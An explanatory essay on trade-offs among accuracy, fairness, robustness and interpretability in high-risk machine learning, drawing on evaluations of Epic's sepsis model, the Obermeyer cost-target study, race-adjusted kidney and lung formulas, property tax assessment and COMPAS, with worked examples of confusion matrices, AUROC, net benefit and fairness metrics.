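# Weighing accuracy, fairness, robustness and interpretability before deploying machine learning in high-risk settings

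## The four properties and why accuracy alone does not decide deployment

A machine learning model is a program that learns its rules from past data instead of having a programmer write them. Hospitals use these models to identify patients who may get worse, lenders to estimate who will repay, and courts to estimate who will miss a trial date. Four properties come up in almost every decision about whether a model is good enough to deploy. Accuracy is how well the predictions match what happens. Fairness concerns how the errors and benefits fall across groups of people. Robustness is whether performance holds up when conditions change or someone tampers with the inputs. Interpretability is whether a person can follow how the model reaches its output. A model can do well on one property and badly on another, so choosing a model usually means weighing them against each other.

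### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is an extreme response to infection in which organs begin to fail. About one in three patients who die in a US hospital has it. Early treatment matters but the signs are easy to miss, so in 2018 the electronic health record company Epic Systems released a model that scores each inpatient's risk from 0 to 100 several times an hour. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Staff get an alert when a score passes a threshold the hospital sets.

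In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 hospitalizations at their own institution, where its AUROC was 0.63. Here, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who does not; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At the alert threshold in use, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis and still raised alerts on 18% of hospitalizations. *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) cites this as the standard example of a model that passed its internal tests and failed in practice.

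Epic's own figure had been 0.76 to 0.83. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explained the difference in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and had counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one federal agencies use and excluded alerts that came after a clinician had already acted.

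The model's measured accuracy depended heavily on when its scores were taken. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) re-evaluated it on 77,582 Michigan hospitalizations. The AUROC was 0.87 when they counted every score up to discharge, but 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when they also excluded scores that came after a first sign of treatment, such as an order for antibiotics or a blood culture. Some of the fall may be because earlier scores draw on fewer test results. But the model's inputs included antibiotics, and much of its apparent accuracy seems to have come from the decisions of the doctors it was meant to alert.

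Epic released a second version in 2022 that uses a different type of model, targets a clinical definition of sepsis, and can be retrained on each hospital's records. The new version is clearly better. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems and found AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version at the same sites. But with the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients went on to develop sepsis.

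Other evaluations of the second version show that its measured accuracy depends heavily on how sepsis is defined and how predictions are scored. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, applied three standard definitions to the same 198,494 encounters in Massachusetts and got AUROCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, got 0.86 when they judged the model by each patient's highest score. When they tested whether each hourly score predicted sepsis within the next eight hours, they got 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for every true one. Wong and Dutta and their colleagues also judged individual scores, over windows of four or eight hours, and got much higher AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86. Tuttle and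 colleagues tested the generic version without local retraining, so their figure is probably near the bottom of the range.

Epic told Wong and colleagues that more than 100 organizations were still running the old version of its sepsis model in August 2025. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reported that a 2026 meta-analysis put the sepsis model's pooled AUROC at 0.65. Epic replied that the underlying studies had mostly tested first-generation models. That is a fair point, but it is a weaker defence while so many organizations still use a first-generation model.

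None of these figures measures whether patients do better. However high a model's AUROC, its alerts help patients only if someone acts on them. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, describes a randomised trial with 598 emergency patients in which a sepsis flag, together with an automatic notice to the pharmacist, cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at another health system acknowledged just 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023.

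### Accuracy has several measures

An invented example keeps the terms apart. A hospital runs a model on 1,000 inpatients to predict who will need intensive care within a day, and 100 of them do. The hospital picks a decision threshold, the predicted risk above which the model's output triggers an action, and sends a nurse to every patient above it. A confusion matrix sets what the model flagged against what happened:

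| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed intensive care | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Did not need it | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 160 | 840 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model flags, here 70 of 100, or 70%. The other 30% is the false negative rate. Specificity is the share of non-cases that the model does not flag, here 810 of 900, or 90%, so the false positive rate is 10%. A nurse cares more about the positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who are true cases, which is 70 of 160, or 44%.

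Accuracy in the everyday sense, the share of all predictions that are right, is 88%. A model that never flagged anybody would score 90%. When an outcome is rare, a model that flags no one can therefore have higher accuracy than one that flags some people.

Rarity also explains why sepsis alerts are so often false. If sensitivity stays at 70% and specificity at 90%, but only 30 of the 1,000 patients need intensive care, the model catches 21 of them and raises 97 false alarms. The positive predictive value falls from 44% to 18%. Sepsis occurred in about 3% of encounters in the study by Wong and colleagues, and a fairly good model still produced mostly false alarms.

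AUROC does not depend on a threshold. The invented hospital has 100 patients who needed intensive care and 900 who did not, so there are 90,000 ways to pair one of each. An AUROC of 0.85 means that the model gives the sicker patient the higher score in 76,500 of those pairs. AUROC is useful for comparing models before anyone has picked a threshold, but people misread it. The commentary with the 13% figure misreports the AUROC of 0.87 that Kamran and colleagues measured, claiming that the model "identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases". On the same scores, at the threshold Michigan used, sensitivity was 79% and the positive predictive value was 16%.

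AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it is also unaffected by their size. If every predicted risk were halved, the AUROC would not change, but a patient correctly given a 20% risk would now be given 10%. Calibration measures how closely predicted risks match observed frequencies. In a well-calibrated model, about 20% of patients given a 20% risk have the outcome. A doctor who uses a predicted probability to decide on a risky treatment needs good calibration at least as much as good ranking. Epic's scores look like percentages, but Dutta and colleagues warn that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk of sepsis.

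### Fairness, robustness and interpretability

Suppose that 600 of the 1,000 patients belong to group A and 400 to group B, and that 10% of each group need intensive care. The model catches 48 of the 60 cases in group A and 22 of the 40 in group B. The overall confusion matrix is unchanged, but the false negative rate is 20% in group A and 45% in group B. A difference between groups in a chosen metric is called a fairness gap, and here the gap in false negative rate is 25 percentage points.

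The size of the gap between the groups depends on which quantity is compared. If the false positive rate is 10% in both groups, the model flags 17% of group A and 14.5% of group B. This is close to demographic parity, which requires the model to flag the same share of every group, but far from equalized odds, which requires false positive and false negative rates to be the same in every group. Feng, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Fair Machine Learning in Healthcare*, class demographic parity as a measure of equal allocation and equalized odds as a measure of equal performance. People disagree about which of these a given decision calls for.

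A good AUROC can also hide real gaps between groups. In the data of Tuttle and colleagues, Epic's second version had an AUROC of 0.87 for patients under 34 and 0.75 for patients over 69, so by that measure it worked better for the younger group. But at a single threshold for everyone, it caught 35% of sepsis cases in the younger group and 67% in the older group. The 35% is rough because the younger group had only 54 cases. Younger patients mostly had low scores, even when they were about to develop sepsis. Among patients without sepsis, 32% of the older group set off a false alarm, compared with under 1% of the younger group. Wong and colleagues audited the model for fairness and found nothing concerning, but they compared groups on scores and AUROC, and such a comparison can overlook a large gap in missed cases.

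Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2022), in *A.I. Robustness*, distinguish natural from adversarial robustness. Natural robustness concerns distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. To test for it, the hospital can fill in the same confusion matrix with patients from another site or a later year and see how much the numbers change. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the first version of Epic's model performed considerably worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions at once. A shift can also be sudden. In April 2020, within a month of its first COVID-19 hospitalization, the University of Michigan paused the model's alerts after reports from nurses.

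Retraining on local data helps, but a threshold chosen at one site still can't be assumed to work at another. All four health systems in the study by Wong and colleagues had tuned the second version to their own patients, yet the score threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory. A hospital like Michigan that copied Emory's threshold would miss far more patients than it expected.

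Adversarial robustness is resistance to small input changes that someone chooses to make the model err. In the hypothetical hospital, a doctor short of intensive care beds might alter a recorded breathing rate slightly until a patient crosses the threshold. Random errors of the same size might never matter, because most of them occur where the model's output is stable, but a person who wants a particular output can search for a change that produces it. A model that performs well at new hospitals may therefore still be easy to manipulate, so the two weaknesses need separate tests.

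Interpretability can come from the model itself or from an explanation added later. An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow how it reaches each output. The hospital could use a score card that gives two points for low blood pressure, one for age over 70 and so on, and any nurse could redo the sum. For a complex model, a separate method can produce a post hoc explanation of an output after training, such as a list of the inputs that raised a patient's score the most. These explanations can lack fidelity. Sanderson, Douglas and Lu (2023) point out in *Implementing Responsible AI* that an explanation from a simplified stand-in may not reflect what the original model does.

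They also separate explainability from transparency, which means disclosing how developers built and tested a system. Epic's model is a good example of the difference. Its first version was a logistic regression, essentially a weighted sum, which is about as easy to interpret as a statistical model can be, but it was proprietary. If outsiders had been able to inspect it, someone might have noticed antibiotic orders among the inputs and asked how the AUROC would change without them, years before Kamran and colleagues did.

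### What makes a setting high-risk

Whether a model is high-risk depends more on its use than on the model itself. In high-risk settings, errors are severe. Dutta and colleagues cite research linking each hour's delay in treating sepsis with a 4% increase in mortality. Some errors also do more harm than others. A false alarm takes some of a nurse's time and perhaps leads to an unneeded blood test, while a missed case can kill. Ordinary accuracy counts the two equally. If the invented model missed 90 patients and raised 30 false alarms, instead of missing 30 and raising 90, its accuracy would still be 88%, but it would catch only 10 of the 100 people who needed intensive care.

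Many of these errors are hard to reverse. A bank can reconsider a loan, but the house may have gone to another buyer, and no court can give back a month in jail. The people affected also rarely choose the system. Patients who arrive by ambulance do not pick the hospital's software, and defendants do not pick the court's. In an ordinary market, dissatisfied customers leave a bad product and its seller loses business. That pressure is mostly missing here, so the institution that uses the model and whoever oversees it have to check it.

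### Trade-offs and the Pareto frontier

A trade-off is a situation in which, among the models available, nobody can improve one property without worsening another. Say the hospital has three candidates and scores each on AUROC and on the gap in false negative rates between groups A and B:

| Candidate | AUROC (higher is better) | Fairness gap (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.86 | 12 points |
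| Model 2 | 0.83 | 4 points |
| Model 3 | 0.82 | 9 points |

Model 2 beats Model 3 on both scores, so Model 3 can be eliminated. Model 2's gap is 8 points smaller than Model 1's, but its AUROC is 0.03 lower. Models 1 and 2 make up the Pareto frontier, the set of models for which no other available model is at least as good on every property and better on at least one. Choosing between models on the frontier requires a further judgment, here whether the 8-point fairness gain justifies the lower AUROC, and that depends on what the errors do to people.

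Both definitions depend on which models are available. Suppose the hospital's analysts find a Model 4 with an AUROC of 0.86 and a gap of 5 points. Model 1 is no longer on the frontier, and choosing Model 2 over Model 4 reduces the gap by only one point for the same 0.03 loss in AUROC. Most of the conflict between accuracy and fairness came from having only the original three models to choose from.

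Some conflicts hold for every possible model, but showing this requires a proof. Suppose there are two groups of 500 patients, and 100 patients in the first and 50 in the second will need intensive care. A perfect model flags 100 and 50, which violates demographic parity because the two groups are flagged at different rates. Any model that flags the same number in both groups, say x, makes at least |100 − x| errors in the first and |50 − x| in the second, for a total of at least 50. A better-known impossibility result shows that several popular fairness criteria cannot all hold when groups differ in how common the outcome is. Equalized odds and accuracy do not conflict in principle, because a perfect model makes no errors in any group. When they conflict in practice, the cause is imperfect models and data.

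Published lists of trade-offs tend not to distinguish between the two kinds. Sanderson and colleagues concluded from the literature that fairness provisions, under every definition, never improve accuracy and typically reduce it. That conclusion summarizes what researchers had tried by 2023, and one model like Model 4 is enough to disprove it. Sanderson and colleagues are more careful about robustness, writing that training a model to withstand adversarial inputs may raise accuracy when the training set is small and is likely to lower it when the set is large.

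Epic's two sepsis models show how easy it is to mistake a trade-off within one model for a trade-off that applies to every model. A hospital using the first version could catch more sepsis by lowering the alert threshold, but it would also get more false alarms, as with any fixed model. At the same 60% sensitivity, however, the second version roughly doubled the positive predictive value, from 7–14% to 13–26%, so a smaller share of its alerts were false.

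Epic replaced a weighted sum with a large ensemble of decision trees using 66 inputs, and at the same time changed the target and added local retraining. None of these studies tested a simple model with the new target and local retraining, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the trees from the effects of a better target and retraining. It therefore doesn't show that Epic had to give up interpretability to gain accuracy.

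Trying other types of model is a useful but incomplete way to check what causes a failure. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that AUROC differed by 0.262 between subgroups in a set of 99,492 hospital records of diabetic patients, and they saw the same sort of failure with other types of model. This suggests that the data is the cause but does not prove it, because better records for the badly served group might shrink the gap in all of the models at once.

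Other properties also matter, chiefly privacy and cost. Differential privacy, which adds random noise so that outsiders cannot recover facts about individuals, usually reduces accuracy slightly, but Sanderson and colleagues note that the loss can be considerably larger for under-represented groups. Cost includes the staff time spent responding to alerts. Dutta and colleagues calculated that, at a threshold that caught 82% of sepsis cases, clinicians would have to evaluate about nine patients to find one with sepsis.

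## Fixing what the model predicts, from which inputs, and what each error costs

Before comparing models, someone has to decide what the model will predict, which facts about a person it may use, and how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm. Many apparent conflicts between accuracy and fairness come from these choices, and some disappear when the choices change. In the best-documented example, a healthcare tool predicted its target quite well, but the target was the wrong one to use.

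### Predicting spending instead of illness

Large US health systems run care management programmes, which give patients with complicated illnesses extra help from nurses and more primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so the systems use software to decide whom to consider. By industry estimates, tools of this type score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines the scores that one widely used commercial algorithm gave to 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. It uses diagnoses, lab results and insurance claims to compare each score with the patient's later health and spending.

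The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk score was above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score, so the score did not measure need equally well in both groups. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. At any given score, Black patients also had worse blood pressure, blood sugar, kidney function and anaemia.

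To estimate how this affected enrolment, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The share of automatically identified patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The problem was the algorithm's target, total medical spending in the coming year. The algorithm did not use race, and its spending forecasts were well calibrated for both Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, such as transport, time off work, mistrust and the way doctors treat Black patients. Because the health system spent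 less on equally sick Black patients, an accurate forecast of spending had to underestimate their needs.

The researchers then trained three new models on the same data in the same way, changing only the target. "Avoidable costs" here means spending on emergency visits and hospitalizations. The table shows how much of each outcome the top 3% of patients accounted for under each model, and what share of those patients were Black:

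| Target | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black patients in top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Switching from the cost model to the chronic conditions model nearly doubles the share of Black patients in the selected group, but that group accounts for 12.1% of costs instead of 16.5%. An analyst who measured accuracy by total costs would therefore see a trade-off, while one who measured it by illness would see accuracy improve as well.

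None of the retrained models came near the 46.5% in the simulation, presumably in part because the simulation used patients' actual health, which can't be known in advance. Doctors did not close much of the gap either. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. Enrolling the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised the share to 29.2%.

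The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 of its own patients and found the same problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. In a trial before any release, the manufacturer and the researchers retrained the model to predict a mix of health and cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

The hospital wants to know which patients the programme would help most, and even illness is a proxy for that. Health systems assume that the sickest patients benefit most. Testing this assumption requires evidence of how the programme affects different patients, which a better forecast of illness doesn't provide.

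### Race as an input

Leaving race out did not make that algorithm fair. In kidney and lung medicine, the problem came from putting race in.

Doctors estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. A widely used 2009 formula multiplied the result by 1.159 for Black patients, which made their kidneys look healthier. A Black patient whose result would have been 18 without the multiplier got 21. That mattered because US patients who are not yet on dialysis can start building up waiting time for a transplant only at 20 or below. A 2021 formula dropped race, and since January 2023 the US transplant network has required hospitals to restore the waiting time that Black candidates lost under the older formulas.

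A spirometer measures how much air a person can blow out, and a doctor compares the reading with the value a formula predicts for a healthy person of the same age, height, sex and, until recently, race. *Research race-specific reference values and lung function impairment, breathlessness and prognosis* found that, for Black participants in US survey data, the formula for White people gave an expected volume of 3.5 litres and the formula for Black people gave 3.0 litres. The first formula classified 36.9% of them as having impaired lung function, and the second only 9.3%.

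In April 2023 the American Thoracic Society recommended a single formula for interpreting lung function tests, regardless of race, as *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* describes. The new formula is still based on the old race-specific ones, since it is a weighted average of them (*Pediatric Pulmonology Year in Review 2024*), but it changes whether many people are classified as impaired. *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* applied both versions to 8,431 people. Under the new formula, the share of Black people with a restrictive impairment, meaning lungs that cannot fill properly, rose from 26.8% to 37.5%, while the share of White people with one fell from 22.6% to 18.0%.

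The numbers will differ between clinics. *Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations Alters Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation* reports that in one safety-net health system's laboratory, Black patients got fewer normal results under the new equations, while White and Hispanic patients got more. According to the paper, the effect depends on which equations a laboratory used before.

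Including race may well improve a forecast of how much air a healthy person can blow out, because genetic ancestry accounts for some differences in lung function between populations. But childhood pollution and poor nutrition also reduce lung function, and a formula that treats their effects as normal for a group will hide the damage. The evidence on disease favours dropping race. Low lung function is associated with higher mortality whatever a patient's race, and *Race-Specific Spirometry Equations Do Not Improve Models of Dyspnea* found that race-specific formulas were no better at accounting for breathlessness or abnormal lung scans. As with medical spending, an input can help a formula predict its chosen quantity and still make it worse at finding sick people.

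Counting the patients reclassified by the change doesn't show whether they end up better off. *Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms*, which covers cases from the US Veterans Health Administration, notes that lung tests affect chemotherapy doses, bone marrow transplants, disability benefits, insurance premiums and jobs such as firefighting. A Black patient with a newly abnormal result might get earlier treatment or a disability payment, but might also lose a job or no longer qualify for a full dose of chemotherapy. A White patient whose result is now normal could face the reverse.

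### Pricing the errors

Even with a good target and good inputs, two models can make different mixes of errors. Net benefit puts both kinds of error on one scale:

Net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

Here n is the number of patients, TP the number of true positives (flagged patients who have the outcome), FP the number of false positives, and t the decision threshold.

The weight t/(1 − t) follows from the choice of threshold t. Suppose acting on a true case brings a gain G and acting on anyone else does a harm H. At a risk of exactly t, the expected gain and the expected harm are equal, so t × G = (1 − t) × H, which gives H/G = t/(1 − t). A hospital that acts at a risk of 10% accepts up to nine false alarms to find one case, so each false alarm counts one ninth as much as a true positive.

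Take 1,000 patients, of whom 100 will need intensive care, and a threshold of 10%. Model A finds 80 of them and raises 180 false alarms, and Model B finds 85 and raises 270:

- Model A: 80/1,000 − (180/1,000) × 1/9 = 0.080 − 0.020 = 0.060
- Model B: 85/1,000 − (270/1,000) × 1/9 = 0.085 − 0.030 = 0.055

Model A is better, even though B finds five more cases, because B also raises 90 more false alarms. That is 18 false alarms per extra case, twice what the hospital is willing to accept. A score of 0.060 is equivalent to finding 60 cases per 1,000 patients with no false alarms. Flagging nobody scores zero, and in this example so does flagging everybody.

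A hospital that would accept more than 18 false alarms per case, which means a threshold below about 5.3%, would prefer B if the counts stayed the same. But a lower threshold changes which patients each model flags, and usually the counts too, so the analyst has to recount at each threshold.

The formula works only if the model is well calibrated, and it assumes that staff can act on every flag. In a programme with a fixed number of places, a false positive takes a place from someone else, and t/(1 − t) does not include that loss. Any fault in the target also carries over into the result. If the care management programme had calculated net benefit with high spending as the outcome, flagging a very sick patient who cost little would have counted as a false positive.

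### From conflicting metrics to conflicting values

Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*, argues that people read too much into trade-offs between metrics. Requiring a model to be fair or interpretable restricts the choice to a subset of all possible models, and the most accurate model in that subset can at most equal the most accurate model overall. The restriction lowers accuracy meaningfully only if the subset contains no model within a small margin of the best. Statisticians call the models within that margin the Rashomon set. Fazelpour accepts this mathematics but objects to treating a loss on the accuracy metric as a loss of the accuracy that people care about.

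A metric can be a poor measure of the value it stands for, and worse for some groups than for others. Spending was a poorer guide to illness in Black patients, so the trade-off between accuracy and fairness was a sign that the model had a faulty target. Metrics for interpretability can fail too. Fazelpour cites a study in which some people lost trust in a prediction after learning that it came from a simple decision tree, although the simplicity was meant to earn their trust.

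Most high-risk models advise a person who makes the final decision. In medicine, for example, a model that does well on the cases doctors find hard may improve their decisions more than a model with higher overall accuracy. Doctors may also make better use of a slightly less accurate model if they understand when to overrule it. The fairness of the final decisions can also differ from the model's, because human and model biases may cancel out or add up.

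An update that raises a model's average accuracy can still do harm if it introduces errors in cases where staff had learned to trust the model. Equalizing loan approval rates can also harm a disadvantaged group over time. To approve more applicants from that group, a bank may lend to people who cannot repay, and their defaults damage their credit and widen the gap between groups.

This argument is right that a conflict between two metrics does not by itself prove a conflict between the values behind them. By the same reasoning, two metrics can improve together while one of those values is served less well. But showing that a particular conflict is illusory takes evidence about that case, and two studies from 2026 show how much.

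### Property tax

US counties tax homes on their estimated market value. They tend to overestimate the value of cheap homes and underestimate that of expensive ones, so owners of cheap homes pay a larger share of their home's value in tax, which economists call regressive. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (Smith, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) examined 26 million home sales from 2018 to 2023, covering 95% of US counties. It measured accuracy as the average percentage error between the assessed value and the sale price.

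One of their fairness measures, the price-related differential, is the average ratio of assessed value to price, divided by the ratio of average assessed value to average price. Suppose a county assesses a $100,000 home at $120,000 and a $500,000 home at $400,000. The individual ratios are 1.2 and 0.8, which average 1.0, but the homes together are assessed at $520,000 against a total price of $600,000, a ratio of 0.87. The differential is 1.15, and anything above 1.03 counts as regressive.

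The researchers first built two models for each of 2,059 counties, one using three facts about each home and the other using every fact available. Accuracy and fairness both changed significantly in 908 counties, and both improved in 907 of those. The researchers then tested a reform that counties could adopt in practice, which was to add public census data about the neighbourhood to a model based on existing assessments. They tested it in 1,619 counties in states without caps on assessment increases, and it made a significant difference in 238. Both measures improved in 229 of those, and the other nine had a trade-off between them.

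The likely reason is that an assessor who knows little about a house will guess something near the local average, which is too high for a cheap house and too low for an expensive one. Better information corrects both errors. The researchers also worked out that, for one pair of measures and with the average error unchanged, a more accurate model is less fair only if the variance of its estimates falls by more than its mean squared error does.

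Property tax appeals can improve accuracy while reducing fairness. Successful appeals correct real overestimates, so they can make assessments more accurate. But they can also make the tax more regressive when owners of expensive property appeal more often. In Cook County, Illinois, owners in the top fifth by sale price appealed four times as often as owners in the bottom fifth.

This is strong evidence that better data often improves both accuracy and fairness when the existing models are poor. It is weaker evidence about counties that already have good models, as Smith and colleagues acknowledge. They also did not require any model to be fair, so they did not measure how much a fairness requirement would reduce accuracy. Their kind of fairness is unusually compatible with accuracy. Assessing every home at its exact sale price would make the tax perfectly proportional, whereas perfectly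 accurate predictions can still violate demographic parity.

The sale price is an imperfect target. Smith and colleagues cite research in which appraisers valued homes in majority-Black neighbourhoods as much as 23% below comparable homes elsewhere. A model that matched prices perfectly would reproduce that discount. Smith and colleagues argue that such a model would still help, because owners in these neighbourhoods now pay tax on too high a value.

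### Rearrest and reoffending

COMPAS is a commercial tool that rates defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. US courts and parole boards use such ratings to help decide bail, parole and sometimes sentences. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) argues that the accuracy lost by making these ratings fairer is not the accuracy that matters.

The COMPAS formula is a trade secret, so researchers trained a similar model on data published by the news organization ProPublica. With other recorded characteristics held equal, the scores in the data were 12% to 19% higher for Black defendants, and the new model widened the racial disparity by about a fifth. The researchers then adjusted the model towards demographic parity. The version closest to parity lost 31% of its accuracy for Black defendants and 4.5% for everyone else. Accuracy in this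 step apparently meant agreement with the high or low COMPAS ratings in the data, which is weak evidence about public safety.

A second test used records of who was rearrested within two years. The article's labels for the two kinds of error switch between sections. On the reading that fits its discussion, making the predictions fairer cut the number of people wrongly rated high-risk from 90 to 3, but greatly increased the number rated low-risk who were then rearrested, from 231 to 421.

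Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that rearrest is a biased measure of reoffending. They cite evidence that Black and White Americans are equally likely to use marijuana illegally, but that police arrest Black people for possession at about twice the rate. Some of the fairer model's apparent errors may be errors in the arrest records. This is a good reason to distrust the model's measured disadvantage, but it doesn't show that the true disadvantage is zero, because nobody has data on who really reoffended.

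The same arrest totals can result from different rates of reoffending, and a model's real errors depend on those rates. Suppose that police rearrest 240 of 1,000 people in one group and 120 of 1,000 in another, and that everyone they rearrest has reoffended. In one possible case, 300 people reoffended in each group, and police caught 80% of them in the first group and 40% in the second. A model that flagged exactly the 600 people who reoffended would satisfy demographic parity and make no real errors, but 240 of those people would count as false positives when checked against arrest records. In another possible case, 300 people reoffended in the first group and 150 in the second, and police caught 80% of them in both groups. Any model that flagged 300 people in each group would also satisfy demographic parity, but it would wrongly flag at least 150 people.

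Obermeyer and colleagues could tell such cases apart because they could compare spending with blood tests and diagnoses. Recidivism researchers have no equivalent data. They can use surveys of drug use to study drug offences, but can learn little from them about how many violent crimes go unrecorded in each group. So Cofone and Khern-am-nuai have good reason to call the cost of fairness overstated, but not to make their stronger claim that fairness constraints on COMPAS "do not reduce the type of accuracy that matters".

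Lending has the same gap. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai describe an earlier study in which a fairness constraint increased a model's approvals of Black mortgage applicants from 4,722 to 12,494. The model's target was lenders' past decisions, so a "false positive" was an applicant the model approved but a lender had turned down. The data did not show whether that applicant would have repaid.

### Conflicts that remain

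Fazelpour says that repairing the target doesn't remove every conflict. Some conflicts follow from arithmetic. Because Black patients were sicker on average, the chronic conditions model gave them 26.7% of its top places, although they made up about 12% of the sample. A hospital that insisted on demographic parity would have to pass over sicker Black patients for healthier White ones.

Other conflicts come from real differences between goals. Care management programmes are meant to save money as well as help sick people. They save money mainly by preventing emergencies, so avoidable costs are a better measure of the savings than total costs. The avoidable cost model does better than the total cost model on both avoidable costs and chronic conditions, but neither it nor the chronic conditions model beats the other on both. The patients chosen by the avoidable cost model account for 21.5% of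 avoidable costs and 13.0% of chronic conditions, and those chosen by the chronic conditions model for 18.2% and 14.8%. A hospital choosing between these two has to decide how much potential saving to give up to reach more of the illness.

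## Choosing a measure of fairness

In 2016 ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to be rated high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the rating was equally reliable for both groups, because similar shares of the Black and White defendants rated high-risk went on to reoffend. Both findings were correct. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that an imperfect rating that was equally reliable for both groups had to have different error rates for them, because 51% of the Black defendants in the data reoffended and 39% of the White defendants did.

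Developers of clinical models face the same choice between measures and often skip it. *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, a review of highly cited models for cardiovascular disease and COVID-19, found that researchers fairly often compared performance between groups but rarely used a fairness measure or discussed what the differences meant. Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026), in *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, counted 63 available measures, of which only 19 were designed for health care.

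### What each measure compares

Suppose a model screens 1,000 older and 1,000 younger patients for a condition that is three times as common in the older group:

| | Older patients | Younger patients |
|---|---|---|
| Have the condition | 300 | 100 |
| Flagged | 400 | 133 |
| Flagged and have it | 240 | 80 |
| Flagged and do not have it | 160 | 53 |

The model fails demographic parity, which compares flag rates, because it flags 40% of older patients and 13% of younger ones. This measure is useful when a flag brings a benefit, such as a place on a programme, and the recorded outcomes are suspect because one group has had worse access to care. It is misleading when need really differs between the groups, as it does here. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) points out that a model can also pass when its selections are accurate in one group but poor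 in the other. For example, a hospital could pass by flagging the 400 sickest older patients and 400 younger patients chosen at random. One remedy is to compare flag rates only among patients with the same legitimate risk factors, such as other illnesses. Matos and colleagues consider that version closer to EU non-discrimination law.

Equal opportunity requires the same sensitivity in every group, so that sick patients have the same chance of being detected. The model detects 80% of cases in both groups, so it meets this requirement. This is the natural measure where the main harm is a missed diagnosis, but it counts only recorded cases. If doctors underdiagnose a group, its undiagnosed patients are not counted as missed.

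Equalized odds requires equal false positive rates as well. The model fails this requirement because it flags 22.9% of healthy older patients and 5.9% of healthy younger ones. The extra false alarms lead to needless tests and worry. Combining both gaps into one number hides which error is unequal. Matos and colleagues advise against this, and *From Biomedical Datasets to Fairness-Aware Recommendations* (Alberola, Copado and colleagues, 2026) also keeps the two gaps separate.

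Predictive parity requires the positive predictive value to be the same in each group. The model meets this requirement, since 60% of flagged patients in each group have the condition. If the value were much lower in one group, more of that group's flagged patients would be treated unnecessarily, and staff might start to ignore alarms for them. But predictive parity doesn't account for missed cases. A hospital could raise a group's positive predictive value by flagging only the most obvious cases and missing the rest.

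Calibration within groups applies to predicted risks rather than flags, and requires them to match observed rates in each group. Without it, doctors who treat patients with the same predicted risk alike will overtreat one group and undertreat another. COMPAS scores were roughly calibrated by race but not by sex. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) found in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that women with a score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5.

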